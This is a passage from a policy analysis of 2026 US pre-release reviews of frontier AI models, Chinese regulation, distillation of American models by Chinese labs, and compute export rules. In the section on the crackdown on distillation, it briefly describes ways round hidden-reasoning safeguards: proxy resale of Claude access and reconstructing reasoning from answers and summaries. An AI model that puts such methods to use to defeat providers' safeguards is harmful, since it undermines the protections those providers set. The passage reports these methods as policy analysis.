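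Testing before the launch did not prevent the suspension. Anthropic says it had spent thousands of hours with the US government, the British AISI and private testers looking for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards. A model could likewise pass a mandatory review and still be suspended later if officials learned of a new problem.

The Commerce Department eased some of the restrictions on Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 returned for everyone the next day, but Mythos 5 returned only for a vetted set of American organisations. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

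Unlike a release delay, the suspension also shut out Anthropic's own foreign staff. If many of the company's researchers are foreign nationals, the suspension may have slowed research as well as sales.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days into the suspension. Customers could still use a better model, Opus 4.8, which beat GLM-5.2 on CAISI's private programming test.

### GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (June 25, 2026) reported that two White House offices, citing security concerns, had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

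OpenAI agreed. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published the next day, the company said it had told the government which partners would take part, but that such a process should not become the "long-term default". About 20 partners had access, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI wins Trump administration approval to broadly launch its GPT-5.6 models* (2026), while CAISI tested the models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made many changes during its talks with Lutnick and other officials. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after a 13-day wait.

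The delay made China look closer than it was. Kimi K3 came out on July 16, a week after GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most powerful new model. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan, the two launches would have been 20 days apart. K3's lag would probably have been the same without the delay, because by Moonshot's own account it trailed Sol overall, and the American models it matched had come out earlier.

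### Whether Washington now approves releases

In early June, Altman said Trump's new order "gets the balance right", according to Lawfare. On June 26 he called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news". Critics argue that a voluntary scheme had by then become an approval regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, points out that the June 2 order ruled out mandatory licensing, yet the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic ten days later. OpenAI then accepted limits on its own model after seeing what the government could do to a competitor.

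The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion and added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval.

The White House denies that it approves models. In July an official said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Quartz (2026). But when Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic, he wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

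The denial doesn't fit Fable 5, because Anthropic was under a legal order and could not restore foreign access without the government's permission. It is more plausible for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had received only a request. Even so, OpenAI waited until the administration gave it what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called a "green light". For these two models, the review worked in practice as an approval regime, with no published criteria or deadline.

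Whether it still works that way is much less clear. In early August the administration finished the testing framework that the June order required, and the leading companies agreed to it at a White House meeting. Fortune (2026) reports that officials would not publish the framework, the thresholds for covered models or the list of partners who get early access. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says the text was still not public on October 13. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

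American companies kept releasing models in the autumn, including Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. Government testers could have had any of these models for 30 days before release without the public knowing, so outsiders can't count the later delays or measure their effects.

The testers are short of resources. CAISI gets $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of the White House's offices. The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

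On December 3, US officials met the companies that had signed the September accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the commitments they discussed, which include minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, but no waiting period before release.

### Whether customers moved to Chinese models

Both supporters and critics of regulation predicted that the restrictions would help Chinese companies. David Sacks, who wanted fewer restrictions, warned that the United States was abandoning its strategy for winning the AI race "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Five Democratic senators asked for clear rules in August, writing that inconsistent policy would encourage customers to "migrate" to foreign models.

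There is little evidence that customers left because of the restrictions. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Sam Bresnick, a Georgetown University researcher, who thinks companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, though he agrees that unpredictable American policy makes the problem worse. DoorDash, the delivery company, plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and send routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models because they cost much less.

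In October, Chinese models took the top three places by use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. That was three months after GPT-5.6 reached the public, and a single month's ranking can't show whether the restrictions contributed. A better test would compare the use of Chinese models in the weeks before, during and after the suspension of Fable 5, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

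Governments and companies abroad may have reacted more strongly, because the order against Anthropic was aimed at foreigners. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, thought it was too early to tell.

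Foreign customers had reason to fear that Washington could cut off a product they were already using. A 60-day review of new models would be less alarming, provided it had a firm deadline and treated foreign and American customers alike.

### Whether the lag changed

Most lag estimates count from an American model's first release, so the suspension of Fable 5 hardly affects them. Its release date is still June 9, even though nobody could buy it for much of that month. The GPT-5.6 restriction could shorten a Chinese model's measured lag by at most 13 days, and only if GPT-5.6 was the first American model to reach that Chinese model's level.

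The Mythos Preview wait could have a larger effect. If Kimi K3.1 Pro reached Mythos Preview's level on October 23, as Raschka's index suggests, it did so 199 days after Anthropic's announcement but only 136 days after the public release of Fable 5. The wait therefore shortened the public gap by 63 days without Moonshot releasing anything sooner. On this narrow measure, the premise that each day of delay takes a day off the lead is correct.

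Launch-day lags on the Artificial Analysis index fell after the restrictions, from 103 days in June to 84 in July and 52 in October, but the restrictions probably did not cause the drop. The lags are measured from American models released in March, April and September, and none of the three known waits delayed those releases. The calculations also used different versions of the index. A broader estimate from late 2026 was still close to Epoch's long-run average.

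The waits don't seem to have slowed the next American models much either. By mid-September, several newer ones had overtaken K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. But only the companies know whether they had planned to release those models earlier.

These cases can't settle how much a delay helps China catch up. The waits for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 overlapped, and both began within three weeks of the end of the Mythos Preview wait, so the effects of the three are hard to separate. There was also no comparable group of American companies that carried on as normal while Chinese developers faced the same conditions. The two June restrictions were too short to have a detectable effect. At their recent pace, American models gain about 0.7 points on the ECI in 18 days, which is well within the margin of error.

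Any effect on Chinese research would also take time to appear, because developers had prepared their June and July launches long before the restrictions. One-off restrictions on a few models with strong cyber skills are also a poor guide to the effects of a law that delays every frontier model.

### China's own reviews before release

Chinese developers already face mandatory reviews. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor Bit Wise, describes how these worked in 2024, based on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers. A company first registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality. If the product is open to the public, the authorities usually then ask for a second, much harder filing.

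For the second filing, the company submits its own test results and gives the provincial internet regulator accounts to test the model before launch. If the regulator doesn't like the model's answers, the company trains it further and the regulator tests it again, which can take several rounds.

The wait therefore has no standard length, and Bit Wise found the procedures poorly formalised and constantly changing. No average wait for 2026 models seems to be public. Release dates suggest the filing can't add many months to every new version. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2, so it either completed any new filing quickly, started it early or didn't need one.

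Supporters of American reviews can argue that China's mandatory checks before public launch did not prevent it from narrowing the gap. Beijing issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023, and estimates of the lag have fallen since then.

Opponents can reply that the Chinese reviews focus on content rather than dangerous capabilities. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content was the regulators' main concern, and the rules require a chatbot's answers to reflect "core socialist values". A developer can often correct a forbidden answer with a little more training. If the NSA found that a model could help design a biological weapon, removing that ability might take much longer and could also make the model worse at legitimate biology.

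This reply is good on the burden of repairs but weaker on the wait itself. A 60-day wait for a political check delays a company as much as a 60-day wait for a weapons test. The more serious problem with the comparison is that nobody knows how fast China would have caught up without its reviews. The reviews may have slowed China down even though it still gained on the United States.

### The export rules of October 2026

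On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, including the most advanced AI models. Companies had to start registering exports of these technologies that day, before the new list was final. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a model would need an export licence if it took at least 10^26 calculations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten.

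No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by October 20, and the largest had used about a fifth of the computing needed to reach it. Four had passed the second, including Kimi K3. The third is worded so loosely that a high place in one narrow ranking might be enough to meet it. The proposed controls would not cover weights that are already public, so developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

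The registration requirement doesn't seem to have delayed Moonshot. It announced K3.1 Pro a week after the requirement took effect and published the weights 12 days after the announcement, compared with 11 days for the original K3. It isn't clear whether publishing weights counts as an export. The requirement covers sales, licences and changes of ownership, but the form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which could include open-weight releases.

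Licensing could have a much larger effect. If every leading open-weight model needed Beijing's approval, foreign customers might have to wait for Chinese models as well as American ones, and would have less reason to switch. Bresnick warned in August, before the rules appeared, that China could one day cut off updates to the Chinese models that companies build their software on.

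## How a US release delay would act on Chinese developers

If Chinese developers depend on American models for their progress, a later American launch would also delay the Chinese models that follow it. Opponents of mandatory review assume that Chinese developers would keep advancing at their own speed while American models waited. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* instead compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. *America First*, a newsletter essay from August 2026, similarly argues that companies that depend on American models would not necessarily take over if those models came out more slowly.

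The comparison matters for the debate only if Chinese developers depend on American models and a delay of one or two months would deprive them of something they need.

### What a follower gains

After a model has learned to imitate text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever worked. American frontier companies now use more than half of their compute for RL and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A developer that distils an American model can skip much of the trial and error, because that model's answers already contain the solutions. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

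ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind. Chinese developers can copy efficiency improvements that American laboratories have already proven, read their research posts and pick up ideas from people in the industry. They can also buy the same specialised data and RL environments (practice tasks with automatic marking) months after the first buyers, for much less. Spies can steal trade secrets or a model's weights.

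### How much distillation there has been

In testimony to the Senate, Toner (2026) described the first detailed count of suspected distillation attempts by Chinese companies. Anthropic had found DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it judged to be such attempts. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity, and all three American companies treated it as a breach of their terms of service.

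By September, Anthropic's count had grown to nearly 200 million exchanges, which the company attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times. Alibaba alone accounted for more than 151 million of them in three months, 80,000 Hours reports.

These counts are a poor measure of how much each company gained. MiniMax made about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the first report, and Alibaba made about three-quarters of the later total, but the strongest Chinese models of the summer and autumn came from Moonshot. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the likely impact of the campaigns in the first report "very mixed". Developers often use a stronger model to clean up data they already have, which helps much less than copying the model's skill at a difficult task. But nobody knows how much distillation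 Anthropic failed to detect.

On September 8 the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models in "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" campaigns. Beijing rejected this, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that distillation is standard across the industry, but that the agencies had specifically alleged unauthorised access. She said the allegations were still contested.

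Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's gains. In July it told a Chinese newspaper that they came from original changes to the model's architecture. Both could have contributed, since a company can improve its architecture and also train on another model's answers.

Almost everyone who has given evidence on distillation has a stake in the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also uses distillation to argue for new policy, and says that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Moonshot has at least as strong a reason to deny distilling, because the Trump administration was reportedly considering sanctions on companies that do it. The agencies' advisory is more independent of the American companies, but the government that issued it was already committed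 to the accusation.

### Whether copying explains the short lag

The accusations, even if all true, would not prove that distillation keeps Chinese models close to US ones. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* says nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that this lag fits a regular cycle from distillation to release better than it fits independent innovation. But two countries that improved at the same rate from different starting points would also stay the same distance apart. The lag was also not very regular over a longer period. Epoch AI found that it ranged from four to 14 months.

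Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* draws the opposite conclusion from Kimi K3. It argues that distillation alone can't easily explain a model so close to the best American ones, and that China is also putting a lot of talent and resources into AI. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on K3's early results, some of which made the model look closer to the American ones than later tests did.

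The best test of how much Chinese developers depend on American models would be to cut off their access and see whether they slow down. American companies began doing roughly that in the second half of 2026.

### The crackdown on distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, the intermediate steps that make particularly good training data, and use automatic filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic has also begun charging for requests that its models refuse as suspected distillation. It says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0% of attempts and from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.2%. Each company measured its own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways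 around them.

ChinaTalk describes several ways to learn from US models despite limits on access and hidden reasoning. A grey market of "transfer stations" resells access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some of these services also sell users' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly after training on the reconstructions. Hiding the reasoning also protects coding skills less, because the customer's own computer usually edits the files and runs the tests, so the customer can see every step the model takes.

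Reuters reported in late November that the safeguards were nevertheless slowing Chinese companies down. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because distillation had become harder, one person familiar with the matter said. Another said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead.

This is the most direct evidence against the premise that China advances at its own speed, but it comes from unnamed people, who may find it convenient to blame Washington or Anthropic for a missed deadline. GLM-5.5 is also a much bigger project than GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in November. It has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many.

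A crackdown on distillation is also harsher than a release delay. Safeguards can restrict access to every model a company offers and don't end after 60 days, while a release delay temporarily withholds only the newest model. If the safeguards delay GLM-5.5 by several months, a two-month review of one American model would presumably delay it by much less.

### The November compute rule

Chinese developers also depend on American chips. According to 80,000 Hours, these chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, with renting as the largest source of access. Until recently, American rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia carrying suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on servers they had rented there.

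A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, targets these arrangements. Data centres outside the United States need a licence to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips supply. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. VOA reports that, according to the department's December 1 guidance, some operators already serving Chinese customers must get permission by February 17, 2027, to continue. The department said it would consider each request separately.

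The rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to Reuters's sources. Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers foreign providers. If it loses all of that capacity, its next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed until mid-2027, one person estimated. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors.

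Chinese chips can't yet fill the gap. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model but that Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to leaked comments reported by Transformer. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Some developers are better prepared than others. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been building systems with Huawei, while Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres.

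Kyle Chan, who testified to Congress in April, expects safeguards against distillation to hurt Chinese developers sooner than limits on compute will, because developers use other models' answers mainly in the later stages of training, which produce the smaller updates between flagships. He expects compute limits to do more harm to the next generation of flagships, which need long initial training runs.

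A release delay would not affect China's supply of chips. The compute rule may lengthen the lag, and it is evidence that China's speed depends partly on decisions in Washington, but it doesn't show that a late American release would slow Chinese developers. A delay could slow them only by holding back what they gain from American models and ideas.

### The estimate of 13 to 14 months

ChinaTalk tried to quantify those gains in December. It estimated that China was six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers closely. The calculation relies mostly on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington.

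According to IFP, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese ones rent abroad. IFP calculates from past growth in capabilities with compute that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that Epoch measures.

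80,000 Hours describes the same estimate differently, saying distillation is worth as much as four times the chips. The two descriptions are consistent if every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings and is worth 13 months, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months and four times the compute is worth 6.5 months.

The size of the US compute advantage is uncertain. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts US compute at roughly seven times China's. The table applies the rule of 3.25 months per doubling to several published ratios, assuming China is 6.5 months behind.

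| Source of the ratio | US compute advantage | Expected lead | Left for drafting to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | 16 times | 13.0 months | 6.5 months |
| Study cited by Anthropic | 11 times | 11.2 months | 4.7 months |
| Parrack | 9 times | 10.3 months | 3.8 months |
| The Freedom Frequency | 7 times | 9.1 months | 2.6 months |

The ratios measure different things. IFP compares leading laboratories, The Freedom Frequency compares whole countries, and the study Anthropic cites assumes tighter American controls. Still, if the ratio is seven instead of 16, drafting needs to explain less than half as much.

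That last column also includes everything else that helps Chinese developers. If they use compute more efficiently, some of that efficiency will be wrongly counted as copying. ChinaTalk doubts that they are more efficient, and cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason why laboratories with less compute would discover better methods faster. Laboratories with more compute can run more experiments. This argument is persuasive about new discoveries, but a company short of chips may still put more effort into using them efficiently.

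The experimental evidence is also limited, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. DeepSeek's small model learned from a far stronger one, whereas a Chinese frontier model would learn from an American model only months ahead of it. Saif Khan, the former Commerce Department official, gave Hindustan Times a similar estimate, saying the gap could almost double without distillation. He started from a gap of three to six months, so his estimate of the time distillation saves is probably somewhat lower than IFP's. ChinaTalk thinks drafting is worth a little more than 6.5 months, because IFP counted only distillation.

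### Which gains a later launch would hold back

ChinaTalk gives an example in which drafting is worth about six months to China and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months. Chinese developers would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries might not change much. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably preserve the true gap and could widen it, because American developers would keep building during the delay.

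The example assumes that drafting depends mostly on public releases. Some of it does not, as the table shows.

| What Chinese developers use | Would a later public launch hold it back? |
|---|---|
| Answers from the newest model | Yes, apart from leaks during limited access |
| Answers from older models | No |
| Published methods | Only if the developer publishes them later too |
| Knowledge that something is possible | Not if the developer announces the model before the review ends |
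| Training data and RL environments | Probably not, because their makers sell them separately |
| Stolen weights or secrets | No |

Knowing that something is possible can itself help developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which laboratories put much more effort into an idea once another has shown that it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months. Epoch doubts that such spillovers are enough to close the gap. But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 63 days before the public got a comparable model, so Chinese developers knew what to aim for from the start of the wait.

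Opponents of review expect a release delay to destroy the American lead, but some people want a delay to protect that lead by keeping models from China. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, proposes that the Defense Department station staff inside frontier companies and arrange a period of exclusive access to important new models before their public release. Chinese companies couldn't query the models during that period.

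The national security think tank CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distil, just as AI may be about to speed up AI research. MiniMax already claims that one of its models helped with its own training. If CNAS is right, keeping a new American model away from Chinese developers for two months would matter more in 2027 than it did in 2025.

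### A simple model of a delay

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. L is the lag between Chinese and American models before the delay, in months, D is the length of the delay, also in months, and w is the share of the delay that passes on to Chinese developers. A 60-day American delay would make Chinese models 60 days late if w is 1, and would not change their schedule if w is 0.

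The American public date moves back by D and the Chinese date by wD, so the new public gap is L − D + wD, or:

public gap = L − (1 − w)D

If the American company can use its model during the review, its internal date doesn't move. Only the Chinese date does:

internal gap = L + wD

For simplicity, both gaps start at L, although the internal gap is probably longer. A lag of 1.5 months is the midpoint of the claimed range of 30 to 60 days, and 6.5 months is close to the usual measured lag.

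| Lag (L) | Delay (D) | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | Public 0.5, internal 1.5 | Public 1.0, internal 2.0 | Public 1.5, internal 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 2 | Public −0.5, internal 1.5 | Public 0.5, internal 2.5 | Public 1.5, internal 3.5 |
| 6.5 | 1 | Public 5.5, internal 6.5 | Public 6.0, internal 7.0 | Public 6.5, internal 7.5 |
| 6.5 | 2 | Public 4.5, internal 6.5 | Public 5.5, internal 7.5 | Public 6.5, internal 8.5 |

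The negative number means the Chinese model would come out half a month before the American one. This happens only if the lag is short, the delay is two months and Chinese developers are barely slowed by it. With that lag and delay, the public gap would stay above zero if the delay slowed them by more than a quarter of its length. With a lag of 6.5 months, the public gap never falls below 4.5 months.

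Nobody has measured w, but IFP's figures put a limit on it for very long delays. If American companies held every model for 13 months, Chinese developers would reach the same level by themselves by launch day, and copying would no longer help them. They would have lost 6.5 months, so w would be 0.5. A delay of one or two months could pass on a larger or smaller share. In ChinaTalk's example, Chinese developers lose about a day for every day of delay until copying no longer gives them an advantage, so w is close to 1. It would be much lower if they still had plenty to learn from older models or relied mostly on sources that a delay doesn't affect.

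L and w are probably connected. If Chinese models are close behind because their developers copy US models well, the lag is short, but a delay would slow those developers too. The dangerous combination for the United States is a short lag and a low w, which would mean that Chinese developers had nearly caught up through their own work. Brookings' reading of Kimi K3 is some evidence for that combination, while Reuters's report on GLM-5.5 is some evidence against it.

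The crackdown on distillation could change both w and the lag. If it works, w will fall, because Chinese developers will get little from a new American model whenever it comes out, but the lag should also grow. In the extreme case of a 13-month lag and a w of 0, a two-month delay would still leave a public gap of 11 months. The case for a short review therefore doesn't depend on American companies continuing to let Chinese ones copy their models.

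IFP estimates that each doubling of Chinese compute is worth 3.25 months of lead, so two months of lead is worth about as much as a 50% increase in Chinese compute. Someone who opposes a 60-day review because it could help China catch up should therefore be at least as worried about chip sales or rentals that would add that much compute.

### Why a fixed wait does not add up

If a developer can keep working during a fixed wait, the delays don't accumulate from one release to the next. After six two-month reviews, the sixth model is two months late rather than a year.

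The delays add up only if a wait also holds up the next model. Suppose h is the share of each wait that does so. The nth model then comes out this many months late:

total delay = D + (n − 1)hD

With a two-month review and an h of 0.25, each review delays the next project by half a month, and the sixth model is released 4.5 months late. If Chinese developers kept to their schedule, the public gap would shrink from 6.5 months to two. The internal gap would shrink from 6.5 months to four, because the American company would finish its sixth model 2.5 months late. If half of the 4.5-month release delay passed on to Chinese developers, the public gap would be 4.25 months.

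Whether h is close to zero depends largely on how a law is written. A review that lets staff use the model, has a firm deadline and exempts small updates shouldn't delay much research. Amodei's November proposal would deliberately raise h by applying the wait to work on the next model.

China's experience is weak evidence for the idea of a single shift. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that in 2023 Chinese companies delayed releases for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. He thinks these delays "genuinely slowed things down". The process later became more like registration. The delays were longer than the Gottheimer bill would allow, and Chinese models still gained on American ones afterwards, though perhaps later than they would have otherwise.

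### Lost revenue, feedback and customers

A delayed model earns nothing from the public during its review, and developers fund research partly from revenue. Suppose a company's revenue doubles every year and all of that growth comes from new models. If every model comes out 60 days late, the company will earn about 11% less on any given date. If that also leaves it with 11% less compute, it loses about 16 days of lead at IFP's rate. This estimate is probably too high for most companies, because some of their growth comes from selling existing models to more people. But they would still lose some revenue, and a small developer with only one product would lose more.

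American companies already accept losses of this kind when they see a reason to. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's measures against distillation might cost it about 5% to 7% of its revenue.

The feedback lost during a delay is harder to measure. Developers learn from customers which tasks a model fails at, and some faults appear only when millions of people use it. Letting a few dozen selected companies use the model during the review would provide some of this feedback, but not as much as a public release.

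Some customers might also move to Chinese models. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reports that Chinese companies are increasingly winning customers around the world because they charge less. A release delay doesn't change the price difference, and there is little evidence so far that customers left because of the 2026 restrictions. The risk is greater when customers are choosing their first model, since a company that has built its software around a Chinese open-weight model may not switch to a US model two months later.

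### Leaks during the wait

The weights of an AI model can still leak or be stolen during a review. In the model above, w would fall to zero for whoever received them, and a Chinese developer could have the American model before American customers did. A review that gives more people access to the weights would add to this risk. Government testers can often work through a connection to the developer's servers instead, though some tests need closer access.

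Distillation should be harder during a review than after it. The first campaigns Anthropic described used more than 24,000 accounts, which were presumably hard to tell apart from millions of ordinary ones. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 vetted partners, a distiller would have had to go through one of them, and a sudden surge in queries from a single partner would have been much easier to notice.

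### Learning to do without American models

Chinese developers could also choose to stop distilling US models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. According to a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase, he said that distillation would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and that it would be difficult to overtake the leaders that way. He admitted that the decision was making the company fall behind. ByteDance has other income and can afford to offer weaker models for a while, but some of its Chinese rivals can't.

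Some researchers at Chinese laboratories have a similar longer-term worry. If AI systems start to build their own successors, the work may require sophisticated infrastructure that a company used to copying won't have. Hindustan Times therefore suggests that American companies may come to regret cutting off distillation, since a China that has learned to lead may be less safe for the United States than one that follows.

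Chip controls raise the same problem. Chan expects the performance gap to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to Chinese chips could make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance that leading Western developers achieve.

This objection is much stronger against permanent restrictions than against a release delay. A Chinese developer has to find a replacement if it expects to lose access to American models or chips permanently, but it can keep its old methods and wait if it expects the next American model to arrive 60 days late.
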